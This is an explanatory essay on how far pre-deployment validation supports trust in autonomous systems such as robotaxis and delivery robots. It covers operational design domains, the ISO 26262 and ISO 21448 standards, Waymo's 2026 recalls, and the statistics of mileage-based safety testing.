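# Design-time validation of autonomous systems and its limits in unanticipated environments

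## Autonomous systems, their operators and validation before deployment

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses and carries out actions in its environment without step-by-step human control. Examples include driverless cars, drones, pavement delivery robots and underwater vehicles that inspect pipelines. Before releasing such a machine, its makers collect evidence that it works and is safe enough to use. For a driverless car, they may drive it on test tracks and public roads, run it through simulated traffic, prove that its software has certain properties and observe people trying to supervise it. A regulator or customer then uses the evidence to decide whether to accept the machine. However, the evidence comes from conditions that people selected, and the machine will also encounter other conditions in service.

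How far does evidence from before deployment justify trust in an autonomous system, and in its ability to support the person responsible for it, when it meets conditions its makers did not anticipate? Where that evidence is not enough, what can checks during operation and after approval add?

### The machines and the people responsible for them

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. The passenger picks the destination but is not the operator. An autonomous system's operator is the person responsible for tasking, supervising, assisting or taking over from it, and for a robotaxi that person typically works in the company's control room. When roadworks close a lane and the car stops short of the cones, the operator provides what engineers call remote assistance by looking at the car's camera pictures and telling it which side to pass on, while the car does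 the steering itself.

A delivery robot is a knee-high wheeled box that carries groceries along the pavement. Its operator also works remotely, may watch several robots at once, and can drive one manually for a few metres when it gets stuck at a kerb. A small surveillance drone circles a building site or a field and sends back video. Its operator, the remote pilot, sets the route, watches the flight and can order the drone home.

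In an overview of validation methods, Ebert and Weyrich (2019) distinguish an automated system, which executes a fixed sequence that engineers worked out in advance, from an autonomous one, which chooses how to carry out a task. A car wash is automated in this sense, while a robotaxi choosing a gap in traffic is autonomous. People still set the autonomous system's goal. *Reliable Unmanned Autonomous Systems*, by Spahić, Hepsø and Lundteigen, describes an unmanned vehicle in the offshore industry that inspects equipment for corrosion, cracks and leaks and reports warning signs to a control room in real time.

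The human role in autonomous systems varies much more than the word "operator" suggests. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, compare eleven case studies from a research workshop. In one, a person supervises an underwater vehicle at the mission level. In another, a triage system suggests diagnoses to a hospital clinician, who makes the final decision. In a third, a robot hands a table leg to a factory worker and should let go only if the worker's gaze, hand position and grip are right.

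Distance limits what an operator can do. In *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems*, Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) list the scarcity and delay of outside help among the features that make such systems hard to assess. A robotaxi at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres each second, so if a remote operator needs five seconds to understand the video, the car has travelled about 70 metres. The operator can help the car through roadworks but cannot react in time if a child runs into the road.

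The J3016 scale for cars, from the engineering body SAE International, defines who must respond when the system cannot handle a situation. At levels 1 and 2, the human driver supervises constantly and must react without waiting for a prompt. At level 3, the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. At level 4, the car must bring itself to a safe state without human help, but its makers promise this only inside its operational design domain, meaning the stated roads, weather and speeds for which they designed it. Level 5 removes that restriction, and Ebert and Weyrich write that a car at this level must manage even unexpected and dire situations alone. A robotaxi with no one at the wheel is a level 4 system. A remote operator may well be useful, but the car's safety cannot depend on the operator answering in time.

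### Verification, validation and certification

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks that a system meets its written specification. That specification may be a list of requirements, a design description or a regulation, according to the definitions in *Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers. Validation checks that the system does what its users need in the setting where they will use it. NASA's systems engineering guidance expresses verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?"

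Suppose a company specifies that a delivery robot must start across a signalled crossing only when the pedestrian light turns green, and must cross at 1 metre per second. Testers time several hundred crossings and find no deviation, so the robot passes verification. The town that ordered it has a road 12 metres wide, where cars get their green light 10 seconds after pedestrians do. The robot needs 12 seconds to cross, so it is still two metres from the kerb when the traffic starts to move. It works as specified but fails validation, because the town needed a robot that could finish crossing before the cars started.

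NASA runs verification tests with instruments in a controlled environment so that engineers can trace a failure to its cause. Its validation tests instead involve typical users and realistic or simulated conditions. Electropedia's *validation* (2024), an entry in the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), likewise ties validation to a specific intended use and the operational environment, and its notes allow the conditions of use to be real or simulated.

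A simulated environment can misrepresent the real one. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study of a robotic arm for grasping debris in orbit. The engineers wrote 20 requirements, including some on collision avoidance and grip force, and checked the arm both in simulation and on a physical testbed, which also only approximates orbit. Some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware.

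Certification is a third activity, and it produces little new evidence about the machine. NASA describes it as an audit in which developers submit evidence from verification and other work, and an authority decides whether to clear the design for use. A certificate is therefore only as reliable as that evidence, and it depends on the same assumptions about the environment.

All this work traditionally belongs to design time, when people specify, build, test and approve the system before deployment. Run time is when the deployed system is operating. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between a development phase and a use phase, which begins once the system is judged to have passed its acceptance tests. They also give each phase its own environment. During development the system interacts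 with developers, tools and test facilities. During use it interacts with its users, its maintainers, infrastructure such as satellite positioning, and intruders who want to misuse it. Both environments include the physical world, but not necessarily the same part of it. Avižienis and colleagues classify any modification of a system in service as development, which complicates the distinction more now than it did in 2004. Under this classification, a car that receives new software overnight briefly returns to design time.

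### Reliability, dependability and safety

Makers' claims about their systems usually come down to one of these three words, and each has a definition that leans on an environment.

Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The notes to the entry say that the interval may also be a distance or a number of operating cycles, and that the conditions include environmental conditions, mode of operation, stress levels and maintenance. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete without the conditions it applies to.

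If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of covering d kilometres without one is e^(−λd). A hypothetical delivery robot that fails on average once per 1,000 kilometres on dry pavement therefore has a probability of e^(−0.1), about 90 per cent, of covering 100 kilometres without failure. If the same robot fails on average once per 50 kilometres on packed snow, that probability falls to e^(−2), about 14 per cent. Testing it only on dry pavement would reveal very little about its reliability on snow.

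Dependability is a broader property, which Avižienis and colleagues define as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They stress that the trust must be justified. Under their second definition, a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, reliability is continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity means that nobody has altered the system improperly, and maintainability means that people can repair and modify it. They also say that a dependability specification must state the acceptable frequency and severity of failures for named classes of faults and "a given use environment".

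Automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk depends on how likely harm is and how severe it would be, and both change with the surroundings. For example, a low-speed bump is less likely to hurt someone in an empty depot than at a school gate. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds the same notion of safety in two legal texts, UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping and EU Regulation 2022/1426 on approving fully automated vehicles. Both use human driving performance as the baseline for judging whether a risk is unreasonable. The EU text makes its criteria specific to the system's operational design domain. The review considers the lack of this reference in the UN text a minor weakness, but it seems more serious for anyone who wants to know what a safety claim covers, since human drivers do much better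 on some roads than on others.

Jenihhin and colleagues observe that a reliable system can be unsafe and a safe one unreliable. The robot at the 12-metre crossing is an example of the first. It follows its specification exactly on every trip, and each time it stands in front of moving cars. Whether it counts as reliable depends on how the phrase "as required" is read. If it means "as the specification requires", the robot is reliable. But Avižienis and colleagues also count a service as failed when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for, so by their definition the robot fails every time it crosses that road.

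A second robot might run software that halts it whenever its confidence about what lies ahead falls below a strict threshold. On a crowded pavement, it would halt every few metres. It would hurt nobody, but the groceries would arrive hours late or never. This robot would be safe but unreliable. Its owner could make it more reliable by lowering the threshold, but that would also make it somewhat less safe.

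Stopping by default is safe on a pavement, but a robotaxi that does so on a railway crossing is in serious trouble, and a drone that switches off its motors falls. One of the eleven case studies in Farrell and colleagues concerns a drone that inspects underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and a collision could, at worst, start a fire or an explosion. Its engineers had to build a function that lets the drone retrace its path and land after a failure such as a lost signal.

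### Harm without a fault

The car industry's main safety standard, ISO 26262, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems. For example, a flipped bit in a memory chip might release the brakes, or a loose cable might disable the camera. Remedies include spare components, self-tests and careful software development. The scope statement in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, a draft revision of one part of the standard, expressly excludes the nominal performance of these systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken.

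An automated car can crash even when all its components are working properly. Ebert and Weyrich describe an accident in which an automated car mistook a white truck for a white cloud. By their account, the perception system was not good enough to recognize the truck in that light, but it may not have malfunctioned.

A second standard covers this kind of harm. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), concerns risk from "functional insufficiencies", and its subject is usually abbreviated to SOTIF. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) divides these insufficiencies into two sorts. An insufficiency of specification means the developers specified the wrong behaviour or omitted the right one. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) gives the example of a braking level inadequate for a given scenario. A performance insufficiency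 means the technology cannot do what the developers specified. The truck mistaken for a cloud looks like a performance insufficiency. The delivery robot at the crossing would be an insufficiency of specification, but neither standard covers it because both apply only to road vehicles in series production.

An insufficiency can exist in a design for years without harming anyone. Unlike a worn cable, which may fail on any road, it leads to hazardous behaviour only in particular circumstances, which the standard calls triggering conditions. Examples are white paint against a bright sky and a light that changes after 10 seconds. The automotive standards address the environment most directly through these conditions.

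The two standards overlap somewhat. *STEAM & MoSAFE* places insufficient components under both, with ISO 26262 covering AI-based components poorly and ISO 21448 including them explicitly. The word "fault" also blurs the distinction, because Avižienis and colleagues use it for the cause of any error, including a mistake made during development. In their terms, the badly specified robot does have a fault.

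ISO 21448 classifies driving scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. For a robotaxi, the four classes might include cases like these.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | A parked lorry on a dry, straight street | Low sun directly behind a traffic light |
| Unknown to the developers | A parade in costume, which the software happens to treat as ordinary pedestrians | A mirrored shopfront that the software reads as open road |

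Writing down an example of an unknown scenario makes it known, and the method works in roughly the same way. Developers look for unknown hazardous scenarios, those in the bottom right cell. Finding one moves it up a row, and they then change the design or restrict its use until the scenario no longer causes hazardous behaviour. Developers must evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that for unknown scenarios they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the work continues until no unreasonable risk remains.

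However, nobody can count the scenarios in the bottom right cell. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, points out that the standard provides no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how often they occur. The standard instead suggests 16 ways of evaluating the residual risk.

Whether an event is unknown also depends on whose knowledge is considered. Spahić and colleagues borrow from risk analysis a distinction between events that are new to everyone and events that are new to the analysts but familiar to somebody else. The short green light is the second kind, since everybody who lives on that street knows about it. Some events are therefore unanticipated because the analysts didn't ask the people who knew about them, which is easier to fix than true novelty.

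Both standards are under revision as of October 2026. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, is in its second edition, published in 2018. Part 1 has been listed as due for revision since July 2024, and the draft of Part 8 is due to open for a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is in its first edition, published in June 2022. Its revision reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, with the scope unchanged.

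### Why the checking came first

Completing validation before deployment was sensible, and for many products it still is. NASA, for example, verifies a spacecraft design once, however many copies it builds, as long as the design does not change. Each copy then goes through a smaller set of acceptance tests for manufacturing flaws. This procedure works because the product is fixed, so what engineers learn about the design applies to every copy and remains true over time.

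The operating environment is bounded too. NASA's qualification tests check a design at the extremes of the environmental conditions it is expected to face. If a valve works at the coldest and hottest temperatures it will meet, engineers can usually infer that it works in between. This approach suits temperature, vibration and pressure because engineers can look up their extremes. Because the product is fixed and its environment is bounded, a single approval is enough, and NASA certifies a design once. Validating before deployment also makes practical sense, since nobody can send a mechanic to a probe near Jupiter, changes to a finished product are expensive, and testing an unproven machine on the public is hard to defend.

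The car industry already has well-established and well-trusted methods of verifying and validating many functions, such as airbags and stability control. ISO does not intend its SOTIF standard for these functions.

Validation before deployment suits a robotaxi poorly. Its software changes after sale, and Ebert and Weyrich conclude that continual updates and machine learning require testing throughout the product's life, not just at the end of development. Pedestrian behaviour also has no known extremes to test against, as temperature does. Jenihhin and colleagues note that autonomous systems depend strongly on the quality of assumptions about their surroundings, which are often dynamic and uncertain. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 already covers activities during the operation phase, but practice has changed more slowly. Farrell and colleagues consider the assurance of autonomous systems an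 unresolved issue, with much of the current work copying methods from conventional machines.

The dependence on assumptions is clearest in a common form of specification, which Farrell and colleagues describe as assumption and guarantee: if certain conditions hold in the world, the system will bring about certain results. For the delivery robot, a specification that states its assumption would read "if the light gives at least 12 seconds, the robot clears a 12-metre road before the traffic starts". Engineers can prove this statement at design time, and it stays true at every crossing in the country. But it is useless at the crossing with the 10-second light, because the assumption is false there and so the specification gives no guarantee about where the robot will be when the cars move off.

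## The operational design domain and what it leaves out

For road vehicles, engineers collect many of their assumptions about the environment in the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016 defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full definition, which covers conditions including but not limited to restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent.

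An ODD belongs to a particular system or feature, so one car can have an ODD for motorway driving and a different one for parking. It records the conditions engineers designed the car for, which may differ from the conditions the car can handle. A car might get safely through a snowstorm that its ODD excludes, or a defect might make it fail on a dry street that its ODD includes. The ODD is therefore a claim about the car that needs supporting evidence.

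### An ODD for a city robotaxi

The international standard ISO 34503 gives manufacturers a common way to write an ODD for level 3 and level 4 systems. It sorts conditions into scenery elements (fixed surroundings, such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (things that move, such as vehicles and pedestrians). A short ODD for a hypothetical city robotaxi might look like this.

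| Heading | Permitted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery elements | Mapped, paved streets inside the city boundary with speed limits up to 70 km/h; junctions with or without signals | Motorways; railway crossings; roadworks that close the car's lane |
| Environmental conditions | Daylight, and night under street lighting; rain up to 10 mm per hour | Heavier rain; snow; ice; fog that cuts visibility below 100 metres |
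| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, buses, cyclists, pedestrians and emergency vehicles; the robotaxi's own speed up to 65 km/h | Trams; processions |

Numerical limits matter because testers can check whether rainfall exceeds 10 mm per hour, whereas engineers could disagree about whether a particular shower counts as "heavy rain".

The table also needs a rule for anything it does not mention, such as hail. If everything is allowed unless the table excludes it, the robotaxi may drive in hail that nobody tested. If only the listed conditions are allowed, hail is excluded, but so is a loose dog, and the car would leave its ODD several times a day. The strict rule is safer in theory, but it pushes the writer towards broad entries like "animals", which cover more than anyone has tested.

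Taxonomies also lead writers to consider different things. According to Brettin and colleagues, Mendiboure and colleagues compared the existing taxonomies and found that they all relate to J3016 but vary in their number of categories. Mendiboure and colleagues' merged taxonomy has six, including digital infrastructure and vehicle capabilities.

### A rain limit that the car cannot measure

People easily confuse an ODD with the conditions the car will actually meet, those in its training data, and those it can detect. The robotaxi's limit of 10 mm of rain per hour illustrates the differences.

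Suppose that summer storms in the city reach 40 mm per hour on about ten afternoons a year, and the company wants to run its service on those afternoons too. ISO 34503 calls the conditions in which a vehicle is expected to operate its target operational domain. Here the target includes the storms, but the ODD does not. The company can see this gap at design time and can close it by improving the car or by suspending the service when a storm is due. But the target is still a forecast, and the car will also encounter conditions that appear in neither the target nor the ODD.

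The training data covers yet another range of conditions. The company may have recorded thousands of hours of driving, nearly all in dry weather, with very few hours in rain above 5 mm per hour. The system would then have little training data for the upper half of the rainfall range that the ODD permits. The same recordings may include plenty of snow from another city, although the ODD excludes snow.

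The last difference is that the car can leave its ODD without anyone detecting it. This robotaxi has no instrument that measures rainfall in millimetres per hour. A sensor on the windscreen responds to drops on the glass and controls the wipers, and the control room receives readings from a weather station 8 kilometres away. One afternoon a narrow storm brings 25 mm of rain per hour to the car's street while the station records 3 mm. The car is well outside its ODD, but every reading available to the car and the company indicates that it is inside.

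Engineers could replace the limit with something the car can measure, such as the distance at which its sensors still pick out a parked vehicle. The car could then detect the boundary, but the boundary's meaning would change, because rain reduces grip and floods underpasses as well as blocking the view. A measurable boundary can also cause trouble when the actual value hovers around it, because the system may cross in and out of its ODD in rapid succession. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a system whose ODD requires humidity below 90 per cent, or a connection delay of no more than 250 milliseconds.

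### Missing factors and new combinations

The robotaxi's table omits standing water. An hour after the storm, the rain has eased to 3 mm per hour, but half a metre of water remains in an underpass. The street is mapped and paved, the rain is light and the traffic is ordinary, so the car is inside its ODD on every line of the table. The omission is the writer's mistake, since water on the road fits under the standard's headings, and a good checklist would catch it.

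A checklist does not help with a factor that the taxonomy lacks. The three headings of ISO 34503 mainly describe the vehicle's surroundings, which do not include the remote operator. If twelve robotaxis request help at once and only one operator is on shift, a car's request may go unanswered even though the car is inside its ODD. Brettin and colleagues point to an "operational envelope" that Rødseth and colleagues devised for ships, which adds the capabilities of human operators and the available fallbacks to the ODD. Anyone claiming that a robotaxi can support its operator would need to state similar conditions.

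An ODD also usually describes one vehicle at a time, but a fleet can change the conditions for all its vehicles. SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reported that disabled cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, probably contributed to severe congestion in San Francisco on July 4, 2026. Engineers who consider each car alone can't easily foresee a street blocked by other robotaxis.

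Even factors that are on the list and harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. The robotaxi's braking distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 65 km/h, or about 18 metres per second, it needs about 24 metres to stop on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and about 42 metres on a wet one (μ = 0.4). If its sensors detect a pedestrian in dark clothes at 80 metres by day and 35 metres at night, it can stop in time on a dry night or a wet day. The table permits both rain and darkness, but on a wet night the car cannot stop in time, even before allowing for any delay in the software.

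Christensen, Köster and colleagues describe this in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) as the difference between an ODD's taxonomy and its ontology. The taxonomy lists the factors and their ranges, and the ontology states how the factors constrain each other. The robotaxi's ontology would specify a lower maximum speed on wet nights. Koopman and colleagues have proposed dividing an ODD into smaller ones, called µODDs, each with its own driving behaviour, so that a car would, for example, drive more slowly on an icy road. Both approaches require somebody to know which combinations of factors matter, and ten factors with five levels each produce nearly ten million combinations.

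A collision that led to a Waymo recall in November 2026 is probably an example of what the operational design domain leaves out. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a robotaxi was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something temporarily hid the officer. Police officers and obstructed views are both ordinary in city traffic, but the software had to recognise that an instruction still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight.

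### Deriving an ODD from data

Experts usually write an ODD early in development, and they cannot easily foresee such interactions. Christensen and colleagues instead build it from recorded conditions. Each record becomes a point in a space with one axis per factor, and the method places a bell-shaped function around it:

α_i(x) = exp(−½ (x − x_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − x_i))

Here x_i is the recorded point, x is the condition in question, and the matrix Σ_i sets how far the point's influence reaches along each axis. The function equals 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The method then combines all the points into one score, called affinity:

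α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − α_i(x))

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold.

Suppose the only factor is rain, the records are at 2 and 4 mm per hour, and each bell has a width of 1 mm per hour. At 3 mm per hour, each point contributes about 0.61, so the affinity is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. At 8 mm per hour, the affinity is about 0.0003. With a threshold of 0.8, the method would accept 3 mm per hour and reject 8. With several factors, the method can exclude unrecorded combinations of individually acceptable values, which a table of separate ranges cannot do. Engineers can also supply points they know to be unacceptable, and the method shrinks the nearby bells until the affinity at those points is very low.

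Christensen and colleagues tested this on artificial examples and on data for two preliminary components of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, one for vertical manoeuvres and one for horizontal. The vertical component had 622,110 recorded points and the horizontal one had 385,925. They knew the proper ODD for the vertical component and had a reference for the horizontal one, so they could score the method on a million further samples for each.

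At every threshold, more than 99 per cent of the samples that the method accepted lay inside the known ODD. Accepting every sample would have given 79 per cent for the vertical component and 74 per cent for the horizontal one. But at the threshold chosen by its calibration procedure, the method accepted only 59 per cent of the samples inside the vertical ODD and 46 per cent of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded flights had never entered large parts of the permitted space.

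Christensen and colleagues set that threshold to wrongly exclude at most 10 per cent of acceptable conditions, provided that future conditions are drawn in the same way as the recorded ones. The test samples covered the space differently, and the method wrongly excluded 41 and 54 per cent of their acceptable conditions. These errors were on the cautious side, but they show that a statistical guarantee can fail by a wide margin when the source of the data changes.

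The method did much better than a cruder one that draws the smallest convex shape around the recorded points. In a separate test, the researchers removed the records from one region of the vertical component's data and treated that region as forbidden. The convex shape wrongly accepted 54.7 per cent of held-out points there, and the new method wrongly accepted 4.2 per cent. When the researchers gave the new method examples from the forbidden region, its error fell to 0.55 per cent.

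The larger difficulty is that the method does not separate safe conditions from unsafe ones. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their ODD reflects where records are dense, so an unsafe condition that appears in the records stays inside it. They did not test the method with mislabelled records or with conditions that change between development and use. A fleet that had often driven through shallow water without harm would produce an ODD that included shallow water, and the method could not identify the depth at which driving becomes unsafe. The method is a good way to find out which conditions the evidence covers, but deciding which conditions are acceptable still requires a separate argument.

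### Leaving the ODD unnoticed

Brettin and colleagues distinguish three outcomes when an automated car reaches the edge of its ODD. The car may hand over to a remote operator as planned. Its software may detect the edge and begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, a fallback that aims to stop the car where a crash is unlikely. Or the software may fail to detect the edge, in which case the car drives on.

A car that leaves its ODD unnoticed may show no visible trouble. Brettin and colleagues imagine a car that can still drive normally outside its ODD but can no longer carry out the fallback. The robotaxi in the narrow storm could be like this. It keeps its lane and stops at red lights, so nobody in the control room has reason to worry. If a camera then fails, the fallback is to find a clear space at the kerb with the remaining sensors. The engineers never tested those sensors in rain this heavy, so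 whether the car stops safely is partly a matter of luck. If it returns to its ODD before anything breaks, the trip will look like evidence that nothing was wrong.

Handing over to a human does not necessarily solve this. Suppose roadworks, which the robotaxi's ODD excludes, close its lane. The car detects the cones and calls a remote operator, who guides it between them. Halfway through, the connection drops. The only backup on board is the driving software, which could not handle the roadworks alone because it was not designed for them. J3016 requires a fallback when a car leaves its ODD, but Brettin and colleagues observe that the standard does not directly address remote help outside the ODD.

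They propose a second ODD for remote operation, limited to conditions in which the vehicle can still perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without any connection. A dedicated on-board system, separate from the driving software, would carry out the manoeuvre. Braking in a straight line would not be enough. In earlier simulations of an urban road with a human-driven car behind, several of the same researchers found that such braking could be unsafe under their assumptions.

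The proposal requires a company to state where losing the connection would be acceptable, which is better than relying on good reception. It is still a concept with a worked use case, and its designers concede that the dedicated system would have to handle some of the scenes that were too hard for the driving software, and that the car could leave the new ODD unnoticed.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

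On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (about 64 km/h). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*, in the Los Angeles Times, places the event in San Antonio during severe weather.

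Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the company's fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the same defect as the car that met the flood. On faster roads, the software might slow for such water without stopping. Waymo was providing more than half a million trips a week at the time, according to its spokesperson, so some car in the fleet would regularly meet conditions that a single driver might meet once in a decade.

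On the day of the event, Waymo narrowed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" for every affected car as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads.

The available facts do not establish whether the flooded road was inside the ODD. The filing does not include Waymo's ODD, and the approved scope may be narrower than the conditions engineers designed the car for.

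The road was probably inside the approved scope. Waymo later changed the scope to exclude "additional operating conditions", which suggests that it had previously allowed a 40 mph road in that weather. If so, the car was driving where the company intended. Its sensors detected the water but its software chose the wrong response, which under the SOTIF standard looks more like an insufficiency of specification than of performance.

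The water may still have been outside the ODD, since it is unlikely that anyone designed the car to drive through a flood too deep to cross. If the ODD excluded such water, the car left it at the water's edge, and its sensors detected the exit. The software had the relevant information and the car continued anyway, so a monitor that only reported the boundary would have made no difference here.

The two answers conflict only if an ODD has a single list of permitted conditions. A car cannot drive through a deep flood, but it can be expected to encounter one and must stop when it does. A more useful ODD would list the conditions the car must be able to drive through separately from those it must recognize and avoid entering. Deep water on a 40 mph road belongs on the second list, and tests would need to show that the car stops in time.

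Waymo's interim remedy relies on indirect signs of water. Weather controls can keep cars away from roads that storms tend to flood, but they offer little protection when a water main bursts on a sunny day. In that case, the software must respond correctly to the water itself. NHTSA (2026) told Waymo in May that the permanent remedy was still under development, and it is unclear whether the company has since completed it.

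### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's second recall of 2026 concerned cars driving into closed construction zones on freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as Waymo amended it on 2 July, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The company restricted freeway driving again and, on 8 June, decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

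Waymo gives two causes, which may have acted together. In some cases, the software did not recognize the construction zone. If the ODD excluded closed lanes, the cars had then left it without detecting that they had, as in the cases Brettin and colleagues describe. At other times, the software gave too much priority to avoiding a different hazard on the freeway, which is closer to the failure in San Antonio. The Phoenix closures were also planned, so the people running the roadworks had information about them that the cars may have lacked.

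This recall did get a final remedy. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo installed software on all its driverless cars that recognized construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. The company also changed its procedures to identify planned closures and gave remote staff more scope to help a car that had entered one. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June and announced the return of its freeway service on 30 July.

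The remedy was not enough. Effective 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three more cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame and another tried to pass a police vehicle that was slowing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had also restricted freeway driving in its other US markets. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall over police directions and a new one over closed freeway lanes. It was still developing a remedy for the latter the next day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of vehicles at 4,488.

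The June software may still have prevented many entries. Nobody can calculate a rate from these reports without knowing how many closures the cars passed correctly. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the November entries. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), found from federal data that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling. A fleet can become safer overall while its makers remain wrong about one condition, as they did here after two rounds of changes.

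The DMV's restriction covers every freeway in California, although the great majority of stretches have no roadworks. This is a blunt way to keep cars out of a few closed lanes, but a rule against entering closed lanes works only if the car can recognize one, whereas freeways are on the map before the trip begins.

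## Test miles, scenarios and proofs as evidence before deployment

Before a car carries passengers, its makers need evidence that it works within its ODD. They can drive it and count the crashes, test it in selected scenarios on a track or in simulation, feed its software corrupted data, or prove mathematically that it brakes in time. These results all depend on assumptions about the environment, which are easier to spot in a proof than in a mileage figure.

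### Counting miles without a death

Driving is the most direct test. Suppose a fleet causes r deaths per mile on average and this rate is constant. The probability that it drives n miles without a death is then e^(−rn), by the same formula as for the delivery robot's reliability. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, testers need a record so long that a fleet with rate r would achieve it with a probability of only 1 − C:

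e^(−rn) = 1 − C

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

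The test could continue after one death, but it would require more miles. The probability of at most one death in n miles is e^(−rn)(1 + rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 4.74. At the same rate, that takes about 435 million miles.

Even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers has only a 22 per cent chance of passing this test by driving 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculate that if a fleet is 20 per cent better than human drivers, testers need more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is better. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years.

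Newer figures barely change the result. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects a 2025 rate of 1.10, which would require 272 million miles without a death or 431 million with one. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement without a death to 294 million miles. But the rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year, so the 2025 figure is the better benchmark for now. The requirement grows as human driving gets safer. At the 1994 rate of 1.73, 173 million miles without a death would have been enough.

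Fleets are now much larger than a hundred cars. The 3,871 vehicles in Waymo's June recall could drive 275 million miles in about four months if they never stopped. But they were already carrying passengers, so those miles would come too late to inform the decision to release them.

Injuries and minor crashes are more common than deaths, so testers can learn about them sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the minimum test distance at 3.9 million miles without a reported injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash. To infer the death rate from these results, a company must assume that software has the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers. A car that never has a minor crash but occasionally fails to detect a lorry would violate that assumption.

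NASA researchers Butler and Finelli had found the same obstacle in aviation more than twenty years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. It would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

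### When the software or the city changes

A mileage count applies to one version of the software in one mix of conditions. Butler and Finelli assume in their calculation that the probability of failure per input stays constant and that testing occurs under actual operating conditions. They note that a changing probability would require even more testing.

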